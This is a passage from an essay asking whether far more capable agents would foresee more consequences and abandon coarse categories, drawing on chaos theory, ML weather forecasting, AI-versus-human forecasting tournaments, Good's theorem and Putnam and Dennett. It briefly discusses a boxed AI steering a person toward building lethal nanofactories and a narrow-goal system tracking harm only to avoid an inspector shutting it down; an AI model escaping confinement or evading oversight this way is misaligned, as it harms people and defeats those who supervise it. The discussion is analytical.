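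### From greater capability to more consequences

The argument that a far more capable system would track many more consequences combines two trends. As an agent's capacity grows, considering each effect takes a smaller share of its memory and computation. More effects also become worth considering, because a more capable agent pursues more goals, over longer periods, with more powerful actions. If an agent tracks an effect whenever the benefit justifies the resources required, both trends raise the number it tracks.

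The first trend is real, but having more computation gives an agent no reason to track effects that don't matter to it, such as the colour of the pots in the five-fact example. More computation also increases the number of effects an agent can consider much more than how far ahead it can look. Suppose every effect has three further effects. Ten steps ahead there are 59,049 of them. An agent with a thousand times as much computation could consider about a thousand times as many effects, but could look only six steps further ahead. Real chains of effects often merge or fade out, so this calculation understates how far the agent could look, but branching still means that any planner that goes through effects one by one needs a lot of computation to reach distant ones.

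A longer horizon can greatly change what is worth tracking. If an agent discounts each day by 10% relative to the one before, an effect a hundred days away has a weight of about 0.00003. If it discounts by 1%, the weight is 0.37, over ten thousand times greater.

More powerful actions have a similar effect even if the agent's preferences stay the same. Suppose the keeper cares slightly about the stream, counting each kilogram of fertiliser that reaches it as a loss of 0.01, and working out the run-off takes effort worth 1. If at most 10 kilograms could reach the stream, the calculation could prevent a loss of at most 0.1, so the keeper has no reason to do it. If 10,000 kilograms could reach the stream, it could prevent a loss of up to 100.

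However, part of the second trend is true by definition. If capability includes how many goals an agent has and how long its horizon is, an agent that gains goals or a longer horizon will have more effects to care about. An agent can also become more capable without acquiring new goals, as a chess program does when it gets better at winning.

### A powerful system with a narrow goal

An extremely capable system could want only to grow as many tomatoes as possible in one greenhouse. It might be able to predict that the fish would die, but they would be worth nothing to it, so it would have no reason to consider them for their own sake, however little computation that took.

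The system might still track the fish to protect its tomatoes, because dead fish could bring an inspector who could close the greenhouse. This partly supports the argument from capability, since powerful actions provoke more responses. Nobody would investigate 10 kilograms of fertiliser, but 10,000 kilograms would be hard to miss, and a system that wanted to keep growing tomatoes would have to take the inspector into account.

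An even more powerful system might no longer need to track the state of the stream. If no inspector could stop it and it had its own supply of clean water, the stream would again make no difference to the tomatoes. The number of effects worth tracking for a narrow goal can therefore rise with power and then fall.

How reliably a system aims to succeed also affects how much it has to track. If it aims for a good harvest in 99 years out of 100, it can ignore a flood that comes once in a thousand years. If it aims for 9,999 years out of 10,000, it has to account for that flood, and it may have to consider wars and volcanic eruptions too. Even a narrow goal can therefore make a great many causes relevant. But this gives the system a reason to track only threats to the tomatoes, not what its own actions do to everything else.

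A more capable system could probably predict many more effects if asked. Whether it would consider them and give them weight depends on its goals. A system with broad, long-term goals would have reason to track far more effects than one whose goals concern only tomatoes.

### How quickly uncertainty grows in a game of pinball

Some effects may matter a great deal to an agent and still be impossible to predict. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos theory to answer the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future because it knew every force in nature and the position of everything at one moment. In a chaotic system, uncertainty grows exponentially over time, so approximate knowledge of the present allows approximate predictions for only a short while.

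Heninger (2023) calculates how short this can be in a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks of radius R stand in a triangle, with gaps of length L between them. The ball moves without friction and changes direction only when it hits a disk. The player wants it to bounce between the disks for as long as possible. A small error in the ball's path grows as follows:

1. The ball approaches a disk along a line that misses the centre by a distance b, and hits the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ.
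2. If the player is wrong about b by a small amount db, the angle is wrong by dθ = db / (R cos θ).
3. The ball rebounds at the same angle at which it arrived, so the error in its new direction is 2dθ.
4. It then travels at least a distance L to the next disk, by which time its position is wrong by at least 2L · dθ, which is at least (2L/R) · db.

With disks of radius 2 centimetres and gaps of 5 centimetres, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. By then the ball might miss a disk the player expected it to hit in the centre.

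If the starting error is e and the largest tolerable error is E, the number of predictable bounces is log(E/e) / log 5. With E at 2 centimetres, the formula gives these results:

| Starting error | Predictable bounces |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres (a thousand times smaller) | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (a thousand times smaller again) | 11.9 |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement precision lets an agent predict about four more bounces. Heninger and Johnson call these "logarithmic returns", and they limit how far ahead any agent that has to start from measurements can predict, however well it reasons.

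For something as heavy as a pinball, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle allows position to be known much more precisely than the width of an atom, which Heninger argues is the limit. If an 80-gram ball takes a tenth of a second between bounces, its starting position could in principle be known to within about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. That extra precision would let someone predict only ten more bounces, and air molecules jostling the ball would probably ruin the prediction sooner.

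Chaos can make individual outcomes unpredictable while leaving their statistics predictable. A player who can't tell which disk the ball will hit on its twentieth bounce may still be able to work out how many balls in a thousand will last that long. Heninger and Johnson note that this is often true of simple chaotic systems, but in more complicated ones the statistics may themselves change unpredictably.

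Some things are also hard to predict for reasons other than chaos. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that the slow movement of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but that errors in predicting it probably take at least 100,000 years to grow appreciably. Earthquakes are hard to forecast partly because conditions inside a fault are hard to measure, so a more capable system with better instruments might forecast them much better.

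### Acting without a long-range prediction

AI Impacts uses chaos to dismiss stories in which an advanced AI confined to a box says something that makes a person speak in a slightly different tone to the next person they meet, starting a chain of events that ends with somebody building nanofactories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts argues that no intelligence could plan such a chain, because at some point the chain would pass through something chaotic.

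This seems right for a plan that depends on one small push and no further involvement. But agents have other ways to get what they want in an unpredictable world. Heninger points out that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps that reliably return it. They score most of their points in the parts of the table where they can predict the ball's path, and avoid the rest.

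An agent can also choose a plan that works whatever happens. A keeper who doesn't know whether next month will be hot or cold can fit both a heater and shade blinds. Better still, a thermostat can operate them in response to the current temperature, so the keeper doesn't have to forecast it.

An agent needs much less precision if it can react as events unfold. If a pinball player could correct the ball's course after every bounce, an error of 4 millimetres would be tolerable, because it would grow to only 2 centimetres before the next correction. Without corrections, the player would need atomic precision to get through 12 bounces. AI Impacts makes a similar point about controlling the weather by seeding clouds, which would require adjustments every day as new uncertainties grew.

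These replies show that a system could become far more capable despite chaos, but they don't support the claim that it would track many more consequences. A pinball player who keeps the ball on the ramps has less to predict, and someone with a thermostat can ignore next week's weather. A very capable agent may achieve its goals largely by simplifying its surroundings so that it has little to track.

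Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence is less useful for long-term goals than for short-term ones, because detailed predictions fail and rules of thumb work best. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that finding good rules of thumb is also difficult, and that reaching the best possible performance still takes great skill, though each further increase in intelligence brings a smaller gain. The Swedish data could also show only that leaders need charisma as well as cognitive ability.

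### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists have long held that nobody can usefully forecast a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead. Their main reason is the butterfly effect, in a stricter sense than ordinary chaos. In pinball, every thousandfold improvement in precision lets one predict the same number of extra bounces, whereas in the atmosphere small errors are thought to grow faster than large ones, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added 3 days, the second 1.5, and each later one half as much as the last, greater precision could never add more than 6 days in total.

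Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged this limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, using GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model. They ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere and compared it with the weather that followed. They calculated how to change the starting state to make the forecast more accurate, and repeated this many times, gradually extending the forecast.

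They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The forecast error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and extended the process to 32 days. By a common standard, these forecasts were useful for 27.5 days, and still showed some skill at 33 days. At 15 days, they were about as accurate as ordinary GraphCast forecasts at 5 days.

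Vonich and Hakim could find these starting states only because they already knew what the weather had done. They describe the result as proof that such states exist, and say that finding them in real time remains an open problem. The adjusted states also helped much less in another machine-learned model, Pangu-Weather, where they reduced the error by at most 21%, at four days, compared with 62% in GraphCast. So some of the adjustments probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults rather than correcting mistakes in the record of the atmosphere.

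The follow-up study *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) supports this explanation. Vonich and Hakim left the starting state alone and made small corrections to GraphCast itself, which improved its forecasts by a similar amount. They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also helped Pangu-Weather. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average error reductions from 64% to 10%. We therefore can't infer from the original 86% how much forecasts would improve if we measured the atmosphere perfectly.

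Researchers also disagree about why errors grow so slowly in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may have little effect on large-scale weather. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the slow growth to coarse-grained training data, which leave out small, fast movements of air. A model trained on such data can learn the average effect of these movements without reproducing the errors they cause.

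Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks that saw only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables about seven times better than networks that saw everything. They then ran Pangu-Weather's four official versions, which advance the forecast by different amounts of time. The version that moves 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that moves one hour at a time.

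The hourly version runs 24 times for each day, so its own mistakes may also have built up faster. The simplified system gives cleaner evidence, because the errors of networks that saw only its slow variables still grew slowly even when the networks took very short time steps. If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, GraphCast's slow error growth comes from its training data and isn't evidence about the atmosphere. In a chaotic model, tiny changes at the start can also lead to very different outcomes, so anyone who knows the right answer has a lot of freedom to steer the forecast towards it. Vonich and Hakim's work reopens the theoretical question, but it is weak evidence that even a very capable system could forecast each day's weather a month in advance.

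Forecasters can predict further ahead if they represent fewer effects. Vonich and Hakim cite earlier work that extended skill to about 23 days by averaging many forecasts, which smooths out unpredictable detail. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly changing features of the atmosphere, much as V-JEPA 2 does for video. It performed about as well as the leading physics-based system, and did better on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

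The details that coarse models leave out may matter in rare cases. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that machine-learned weather models have trouble predicting extremes beyond anything in their training data, and ask whether the missing physics is part of the reason. An agent that predicts further ahead by ignoring small, fast changes could therefore miss some of the events it most wants to foresee.

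### A world that stays bigger than the agent

Even where the world is predictable, an agent may never have the capacity to model most of it. The big world hypothesis is that agents are often far smaller than their environments. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Javed and Sutton, who proposed the hypothesis, expect it to remain true even though computing power is growing exponentially.

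One reason is that an agent is part of its environment and so, as Lewandowski and colleagues argue, always has less capacity than the whole. Another is that the world contains other agents. A trader whose computer becomes ten times more powerful may predict the market better, but if every trader's computer improves as much, the market also becomes more complicated.

If the hypothesis is true, an agent may do better to keep revising a rough model than to look for a final one. A keeper who can remember only a few pests could learn about greenfly in spring, then replace that knowledge with facts about mildew in autumn. Sutton and others call this continual revision "tracking", which is a different sense of the word from tracking consequences.

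In a big world, an agent's horizon can grow much more slowly than its memory. In the Game of Life, the grid of black and white cells described earlier, the number of cells an agent must know grows roughly with the square of the number of steps it looks ahead. An agent with a hundred times more memory can therefore look only about ten times further ahead, even though it knows the rule perfectly and makes no measurement errors.

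Learning the function that generates the real world would not give an agent room to store that world's present state. This is an objection to the rival view that a growing agent's model will converge on reality. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* suggests that, if the model does converge, an agent trained on enough simulated worlds would find that function and could then act in the real world without further training.

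The big world hypothesis limits the share of consequences that an agent can track, but not the number. Suppose an action has a trillion effects and an agent improves from tracking a thousand of them to tracking a billion. The agent now tracks a million times as many and still misses 99.9%. The hypothesis therefore counts against a far more capable system tracking nearly every consequence, but it is consistent with such a system tracking many more than people do.

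### AI and human forecasters

Forecasting tournaments offer more direct evidence of how foresight improves with capability. The platform Metaculus runs a series called FutureEval, in which AI systems ("bots") and a team of its best human forecasters ("Pros") predict the same events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the best bots has scored against the Pros. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

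| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots had almost caught up with the Pros by summer 2026, and the remaining gap could easily have been due to chance. Four of the ten Pros still scored higher than every bot. Although the models behind them were improving, the bots had fallen further behind in the first half of 2025, perhaps because the questions and the teams changed from season to season.

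Some of the later improvement came from better models and some from the software built around them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a compilation of Metaculus analyses up to May, estimates that the leading models were gaining about 0.9 points per question each month. A good "harness", which lets a model search for news and combines several of its forecasts, added another 5 to 11 points.

Other comparisons found similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026) noted that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition. De Neufville works with a company that makes one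 such system, but had argued a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best humans.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that ForecastBench compares the latest AI with human forecasts from 2024. Those superforecasters also worked mostly alone, although they do better in teams. Neither problem applies to FutureEval, where a team of Pros answers new questions each season. Good Judgment also pointed out that the Pros had beaten AI by a wide margin in every Metaculus comparison, but the 2026 results have made that argument out of date.

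Good Judgment's other main complaint is that AI systems may just copy prediction markets. On ForecastBench, forecasters see the current market price for some questions, and the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, matched those prices almost exactly. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by August none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had clearly beaten the prices they saw. The two that came closest were an AI system and the median superforecaster. Matching the market is therefore weak evidence of independent foresight, whether the forecaster is a human or an AI.

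AI forecasters have quickly improved to the level of the best humans, but we don't know whether they will keep improving at the same rate. If they stayed at that level for several years while AI improved at everything else, that would suggest they and the Pros were close to the limit of what anyone can predict from the available information. The change from spring to summer 2026 is too small to show either a plateau or further progress. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) notes that there is a limit to how predictable social systems are, but that nobody knows where it is. Sotala makes the related point that even if prediction has limits, humans may be nowhere near them.

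Choosing an action also requires a harder kind of forecast than these tournaments usually test. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, such as whether a party will win an election. The remaining challenges Alexander lists include conditional forecasts, such as how that party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. An agent needs similar forecasts about its own possible actions, but it usually sees the result of only the action it takes, so its other forecasts are hard to check.

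People or question-writing programs also choose what the forecasters predict. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system can predict an effect when asked, but not that it would think of the effect while planning.

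## Does greater capacity make coarse categories unnecessary?

A system with more memory and computation could model more causes and effects, or it could describe the same ones in finer detail. A greenhouse keeper treats 3 litres and 4 litres alike, as "a light watering", partly because learning and remembering the difference takes effort. A system that could easily remember every such difference might have no use for the category. The argument for this conclusion has three premises:

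1. Agents use coarse categories to save memory, computation and other resources.
2. Finer information never makes decisions worse for an agent that can get it and use it for free.
3. A far more capable system will have the resources to use much finer information.

If all three are true, it seems such a system would drop its coarse categories and use the finest distinctions it could make.

### Why free information never hurts

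The premise about finer information is a theorem. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967, although Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in unpublished notes in the 1920s. Suppose an agent can either choose an action now or observe something first, at no cost. For each possible observation k and action j, let g(k, j) be the probability of k multiplied by the expected utility of j if the agent sees k. The two plans then have these values:

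Choose now: max_j Σ_k g(k, j)

Observe, then choose: Σ_k max_j g(k, j)

An agent that chooses now must take the same action whatever it would have seen. An agent that looks first can still take that action after any observation, or switch to a better one, so on average looking first is worth at least as much as choosing now.

The two sums below are for the keeper's drought, when a day's watering counts as a loss of 7 plants in every 100. Each entry is the loss per 100 plants multiplied by the one-half chance of that weather.

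| Plan | Sunny days | Dull days | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always water | 18.5 | 6 | 24.5 |
| Never water | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Look at the sky, then choose | 18.5 | 5 | 23.5 |

The bottom row takes the smaller loss from each column, so its total can't exceed that of any row above it.

David Blackwell had proved a more general result in the early 1950s. Source A is at least as valuable as source B for every possible decision exactly when someone could produce B's signals by merging A's signals or adding random noise to them. Anyone who knows the number of litres can work out whether a watering was light, so no goal could make the category alone more useful than the number.

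The theorem requires that observing something not change it. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action.

Good's theorem fails for some kinds of agent. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that it doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Skyrms shows that it fails in evidential decision theory, where an agent judges an action partly by what the action is evidence of. Suppose an agent following this theory can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. An experimenter has put $1 million in the closed box if a fairly reliable test predicted that the agent would take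 only that box, and has left it empty if the test predicted that the agent would take both. The agent would refuse a free look inside the closed box because it knows that it would take both boxes after looking, and taking both is evidence that the closed one is empty. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's conclusion "clearly false".

These exceptions are too unusual to justify coarse categories in general. Costello's match is the most relevant, because finer measurements often disturb things more.

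### A mind that works with particles

Taken to its limit, the argument leads to Laplace's demon, an intelligence Laplace imagined that could calculate where every particle would go. The demon could predict what would happen in a greenhouse without using the category "seedling".

In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth, who repaired the good regulator theorem, describes a modern version, an imaginary AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. Its simulation includes people, and so in some sense includes their concepts, but the AI doesn't use those concepts in its own reasoning. Another commenter suggested that it would still build human-style models when it needed them, for instance to answer a physics exam. Wentworth replied that it would have no reason to, because it could simulate how the examiner would respond to each possible answer and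 give the one that earned the best mark. Achieving any goal means bringing about some physical outcome, and the quantum simulation predicts physical outcomes better than any coarser model does.

Wentworth was playing devil's advocate and doesn't expect a strong AI to simulate the world this way. It would take an absurd amount of computation. Writing out the quantum state of just 300 two-state particles can take 2^300 numbers, or about 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Still, the example shows that high capability doesn't logically require coarse categories. If real systems need them, the reason must be those systems' limits or something categories do besides saving effort.

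### When finer information makes no difference

By Good's theorem, finer information is never worse, but it is better only if something the agent might observe would change its choice. Even if telling the two types of Reptol apart took no effort, the theorem would give a pharmacist with a 50% threshold no reason to do it.

The theorem also compares sources of information and does not determine how an agent uses the information it has. An agent that records whether a watering was 3 litres or 4 can still think of both as light waterings. It has a good reason to keep the number, but that is no reason to stop using the category, since a coarse category loses information only when it replaces the detail. The argument that a capable system would drop its categories depends on the assumption that it must choose between categories and detail, which neither Good's nor Blackwell's result supports.

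### What detail costs a very large agent

Information always takes up memory and computation that a finite agent, however large, could use for something else. Suppose a system manages greenhouses. With a coarse model, it gets 95% of the best possible harvest from a greenhouse. With a leaf-by-leaf model, it gets 99%, but the model takes a thousand times as much computation. The system could use that computation to get 0.99 of a full harvest from one greenhouse, or to run coarse models of a thousand greenhouses and get the equivalent of 950 full harvests.

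The detailed model would take resources away from other uses unless the system had no more greenhouses to manage and nothing else worth computing. A system whose only goal is to grow tomatoes in a single greenhouse might reach that point quite soon, but one with many goals may never have resources to spare, even if it has far more of them than a person.

Detail can also use up memory quickly. An agent that wants to know the result of every combination of 20 yes-or-no causes needs a table with 2^20 rows, or about a million. For 40 causes, the table has about a trillion rows, so a millionfold increase in memory lets the agent add only 20 causes. Distinguishing more values of each cause also enlarges the table. A table for ten causes with ten values each has 10 billion rows, and doubling the number of values for every cause multiplies that by 1,024.

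Few real systems need a full table. If each of 40 yes-or-no variables has at most three direct causes, 8 numbers per variable are enough, or 320 in all, and a million times more memory would then make room for a million times more variables. If 20 greenhouse vents affect the temperature only through how many of them are open, a table with 21 rows can replace one with about a million. But to shrink the table, the agent has to find out which causes and combinations it can treat alike. Merging these frees memory for more of the distinctions that matter.

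### When finer categories predict worse

More memory doesn't help an agent that has too little data to fill it. *Optimal categorization* (Mohlin, 2014) studies someone who sees one feature of an object, puts the object in a category, and predicts that its other feature will equal the average of past cases in that category. Categories that are too coarse bias these predictions by merging dissimilar cases. Narrower categories reduce the bias, but each prediction then rests on fewer cases, so chance can distort it more easily. *Categorization in Games* (Jehiel and Mohlin, 2025) describes this as the bias–variance trade-off.

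Suppose a keeper grows two varieties of tomato and wants to estimate each variety's average yield. The two averages differ by 1 kilogram per plant, and individual plants vary around their variety's average with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms. The table gives the expected squared error, in square kilograms, of three methods.

| Plants recorded per variety | Separate averages | One average for both | Best blend of the two |
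|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 32 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.11 |

With fewer than eight plants of each variety, the keeper gets more accurate estimates by averaging all the plants together than by averaging each variety separately. In general, a single average is more accurate when the number of plants per variety is below 2σ²/d², where σ is the standard deviation within each variety and d is the difference between the varieties' true means.

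The example agrees with Mohlin's general results. The best category is larger when outcomes vary more among objects that look the same. It is smaller when the average outcome changes more from one kind of object to the next, when the agent has more data, and when objects of that kind are more common.

This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because knowing the variety makes the keeper's estimates worse only when the keeper uses that information badly. The best blend, in the right-hand column, mixes each variety's own average with the average for both, and gives the variety's own average more weight as records accumulate. It has the smallest error in every row, so a keeper who uses it gains from knowing the variety. To choose the weights, the keeper needs some idea of how much varieties tend to differ, which a system with wide experience of plants might well have. Mohlin's result is therefore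 a weaker reason to merge categories for a sophisticated statistician than for someone who only takes averages. But the blend still needs the coarse category, because it uses the average for all tomatoes to correct the average for each variety.

A very capable system would also have far more data than a person, but finer distinctions increase the need for data as quickly as the need for memory. If a billion records are split evenly by 20 yes-or-no features, each group has nearly a thousand records. With 40 features, there are more than a thousand groups for every record.

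Data are also spread unevenly across situations. In Jehiel and Mohlin's model, players learn a game from records of how others have played it, and a category must normally contain some minimum number of records. In the model's main case, that minimum shrinks towards zero while mistakes become rarer. The players eventually give every situation that arises in normal play its own category, but they still have to group the situations that arise only by mistake. Similarly, a system with enormous experience might distinguish finely between kinds of ordinary weather but have only broad categories for disasters.

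Daskalova and Vriend show in *Categorization and Coordination* that coarse categories may be best for someone with few past cases, and argue that the need to coordinate with others is a further reason to use them. The tomato example suggests why. Suppose two keepers each have records of four different plants per variety and must agree on a price based on expected yield. Their estimates for a variety typically differ by about 1.4 kilograms if both average each variety separately, but by 1 kilogram if both use one average for all tomatoes.

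### Putnam's peg

An agent might settle for coarse categories because it lacks computation or data. Some philosophers argue that such categories would be valuable even to an agent with enough of both, because they capture something that a complete description of the details leaves out.

Hilary Putnam describes a wooden board with two holes, a circle 1 inch across and a square 1 inch on each side. A 15/16-inch cubical peg fits through the square hole but not the round one, because it is rigid and each face measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. Putnam held that a list of all the particles in the peg and board would not explain this result, or would be at best a "terrible" explanation, even if someone could deduce the result from it. Such a list makes the relevant facts hard to find among the irrelevant ones, and it applies only to this peg and this board. The explanation from shape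 also covers pegs made of steel or ice, much as "red" covers every target the pigeon pecks at.

Putnam was arguing against reductionists, who hold that physics can in principle explain whatever the higher-level sciences explain. In *Putnam on reductionism*, Lugg replies on their behalf that a deduction may count as an explanation without being a revealing one, and that reductionists only need to derive higher-level laws from lower-level ones, whether or not the derivation helps anybody understand them. Sober (1999) makes a similar point in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* by comparing the list of particles with the claim that the peg fits because it is green. The colour explains nothing, because it has no effect on whether the peg fits. The list does explain the fit, though in more detail than most people want. Sober considers the choice between a broad explanation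 and a detailed one a matter of taste.

Details can also be very useful. Suppose cigarette smoke always contains one of two harmful ingredients, one causing cancer in 30% of the smokers who inhale it and the other in 10%. If the two are equally common, smoking causes cancer in 20% of smokers overall, but that figure is wrong for both groups. Sober points out that the ingredients might also cause different tumours that respond to different treatments, so a cancer researcher who treated smoking as a single cause would miss a difference that matters for treatment.

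Another reply is that the members of a coarse category may have more in common physically than Putnam's side assumed. Early critics such as Jaegwon Kim and David Lewis questioned whether things of the same higher-level kind have nothing physical in common, according to *Multiple Realizability* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. If all examples of memory share some neural property, a detailed neural description could pick out the same category.

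Sober concedes that when a unified theory and a disunified one fit the data about equally well, the unified one will often predict new cases more accurately. This is a reason, independent of taste, to believe the unified theory. But it seems to be Mohlin's reason again, because it applies to someone who is still learning from limited data. Putnam's peg example shows that the right coarse category can make an explanation shorter and more general. That is valuable to any agent that will meet more pegs and would like to avoid simulating each one, but it doesn't show that Laplace's demon would need the category "square".

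### Dennett's Martians

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett develops an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick into a harder case, about Martians who find people as simple as engineers find thermostats. The Martians can follow every particle on Wall Street and predict the closing stock prices days ahead, without thinking of anyone as having beliefs or desires. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. But countless other movements, even by other people, would have affected the market in the same way. Dennett argues that Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern in the world.

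*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a similar example about animals. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. Someone who knows that it wants food can group all this behaviour together, but no single chemical explanation covers just these cases.

The Martians predict everything perfectly, and they can also calculate what would have happened had the broker sent a letter. Missing the pattern may leave them without some understanding, but it is hard to think of any other goal it would hinder. In this extreme case, Sober's view that the choice of explanation is a matter of taste seems about right.

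Dennett's next example shows a more practical advantage of coarse categories. A Martian and an Earthling compete to predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner answers her telephone. She repeats the caller's news that he will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to buy a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but needs vast amounts of information, including how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. The Earthling's success without this information looks like magic to the Martian.

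An agent that couldn't see the other car could not do the Martian's calculation, however fast its computer was. The Earthling can still predict the result, because a person who wants to bring a guest and some wine home will adjust to traffic and will try another shop if the first is closed. Dennett writes that such patterns absorb physical disturbances. Coarse categories can therefore make up for missing information as well as slow computation. Even a far more capable system would often lack the necessary details, since tiny measurement errors grow quickly in chaotic systems.

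Dennett also notices a flaw in the story, which is that a Martian who enters a contest with an Earthling already treats this one human as having beliefs and wanting to win. He concludes that Martians who theorise and communicate must have the concepts of belief and desire, at least for describing themselves, even if they fail to apply them to us. A mind that thinks only about particles is therefore harder to imagine than it first seemed. Dennett's conclusion isn't quite secure, because Wentworth's imaginary AI might treat a conversation as one more physical process to simulate.

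### Using several grains at once

An agent with more capacity can add fine categories, keep the coarse ones, and switch between them as the task requires. In Dennett's example, people predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its settings and assuming it will work as designed, without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that assumption fails and they have to consider what the clock is made of.

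*Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, which builds on the hypothesis that very different minds will settle on the same categories, argues that an AI forced to use only the lowest-level model of its environment would need vastly more computation or data to perform as well as one that could use higher-level models. In the essay's example of a door, someone across the room only needs to know things like whether it is open and what it is made of, because the movements of its atoms average out before they can affect anything that far away. Someone examining the door with an electron microscope needs much finer categories, and a taxi driver on the way to the house doesn't need to know whether the door is open at all. Mathematicians also work at several levels. They could in principle define cosine using the basic axioms of set theory, but they reason about it as an object with its own properties.

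Coarse categories can become more useful as an agent takes on larger problems. Suppose an agent wants to find the best of a million plans. Checking them individually takes a million steps. If the plans fall into 1,000 groups of 1,000, and the agent can judge in one step how good a group's best plan is, it can find the best group in 1,000 steps and the best plan in that group in another 1,000. Grouping shortens the search by a factor of 500. With a trillion plans in a million groups of a million, the search takes two million steps, which shortens it by a factor of 500,000. These savings depend on having categories that let the agent judge a group without examining its members.

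In the shop simulation by Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, broad categories fell out of use once the agent could process enough information. They were no longer useful because there were only 13 known products and one fixed task. They would be useful again if the shop began to sell a fourteenth product, such as a new laptop. A system that had kept the category "computers" could recommend that category's best-seller to the laptop's first buyer, while a system that knew only the 13 items would have to learn from scratch. Agents with greater capacity are therefore most likely to keep coarse categories if they face new things and varied tasks.

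As with the merged insurance plans, predictions based on "a light watering" can become wrong when the mix of cases in that category changes. Only an agent that also keeps the detailed records can detect this and correct the category. An agent with several levels of detail must also judge which one is relevant. A surprise, such as an alarm clock failing to ring, can prompt it to look closer, but some coarse models, like the tribe's, are wrong without ever producing a surprise.

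### Which categories might disappear

Some human categories would probably be useless to a system with far more capacity. People couldn't memorise the right action for every combination of ten greenhouse conditions, so they rely on a few rough rules. A phone could store all the actions in a table. Given enough data to fill it in, a system that used the table would make better decisions than one that used the rough rules, if many of the combinations those rules merge call for different actions. The system might use the category "a light watering" only to talk to the keeper, not to decide how much to water.

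Whether a distinction is worth making also depends on the stakes, because its value grows with the possible gain while the effort it takes usually stays the same. If distinguishing two similar soils takes effort worth 1 unit and raises the chance of a good harvest by 0.1 percentage points, it is worthwhile only when a good harvest is worth more than 1,000 units. A gardener could sensibly treat the soils alike, while a system responsible for a whole country's farms would have good reason to tell them apart.

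Higher stakes can also favour coarser categories. Al-Najjar and Pai (2014), in *Coarse decision making and overfitting*, study people who rely on classical statistics and choose simpler decision rules than they could use, to avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones. How coarse their rules are depends mainly on how much data they have, but they may also choose coarser rules as the stakes rise. This makes sense if higher stakes make acting on a false pattern more harmful without bringing better data. The most serious decisions often concern rare events. A system that has recorded every watering in a greenhouse for a century may have recorded only two roof collapses, too few to tell whether wet snow and dry snow need separate categories.

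## Would the categories that remain resemble human ones?

A far more capable system that still uses coarse categories might not use human ones. For example, it could sort a century of greenhouse records into groups that predict harvests very well but match no word in any language. Very different agents should end up with similar categories if categories come mainly from the structure of the world. If they come mainly from an agent's goals, senses and memory, a system that differs from people in those respects should divide the world differently.

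### Details that fade with distance

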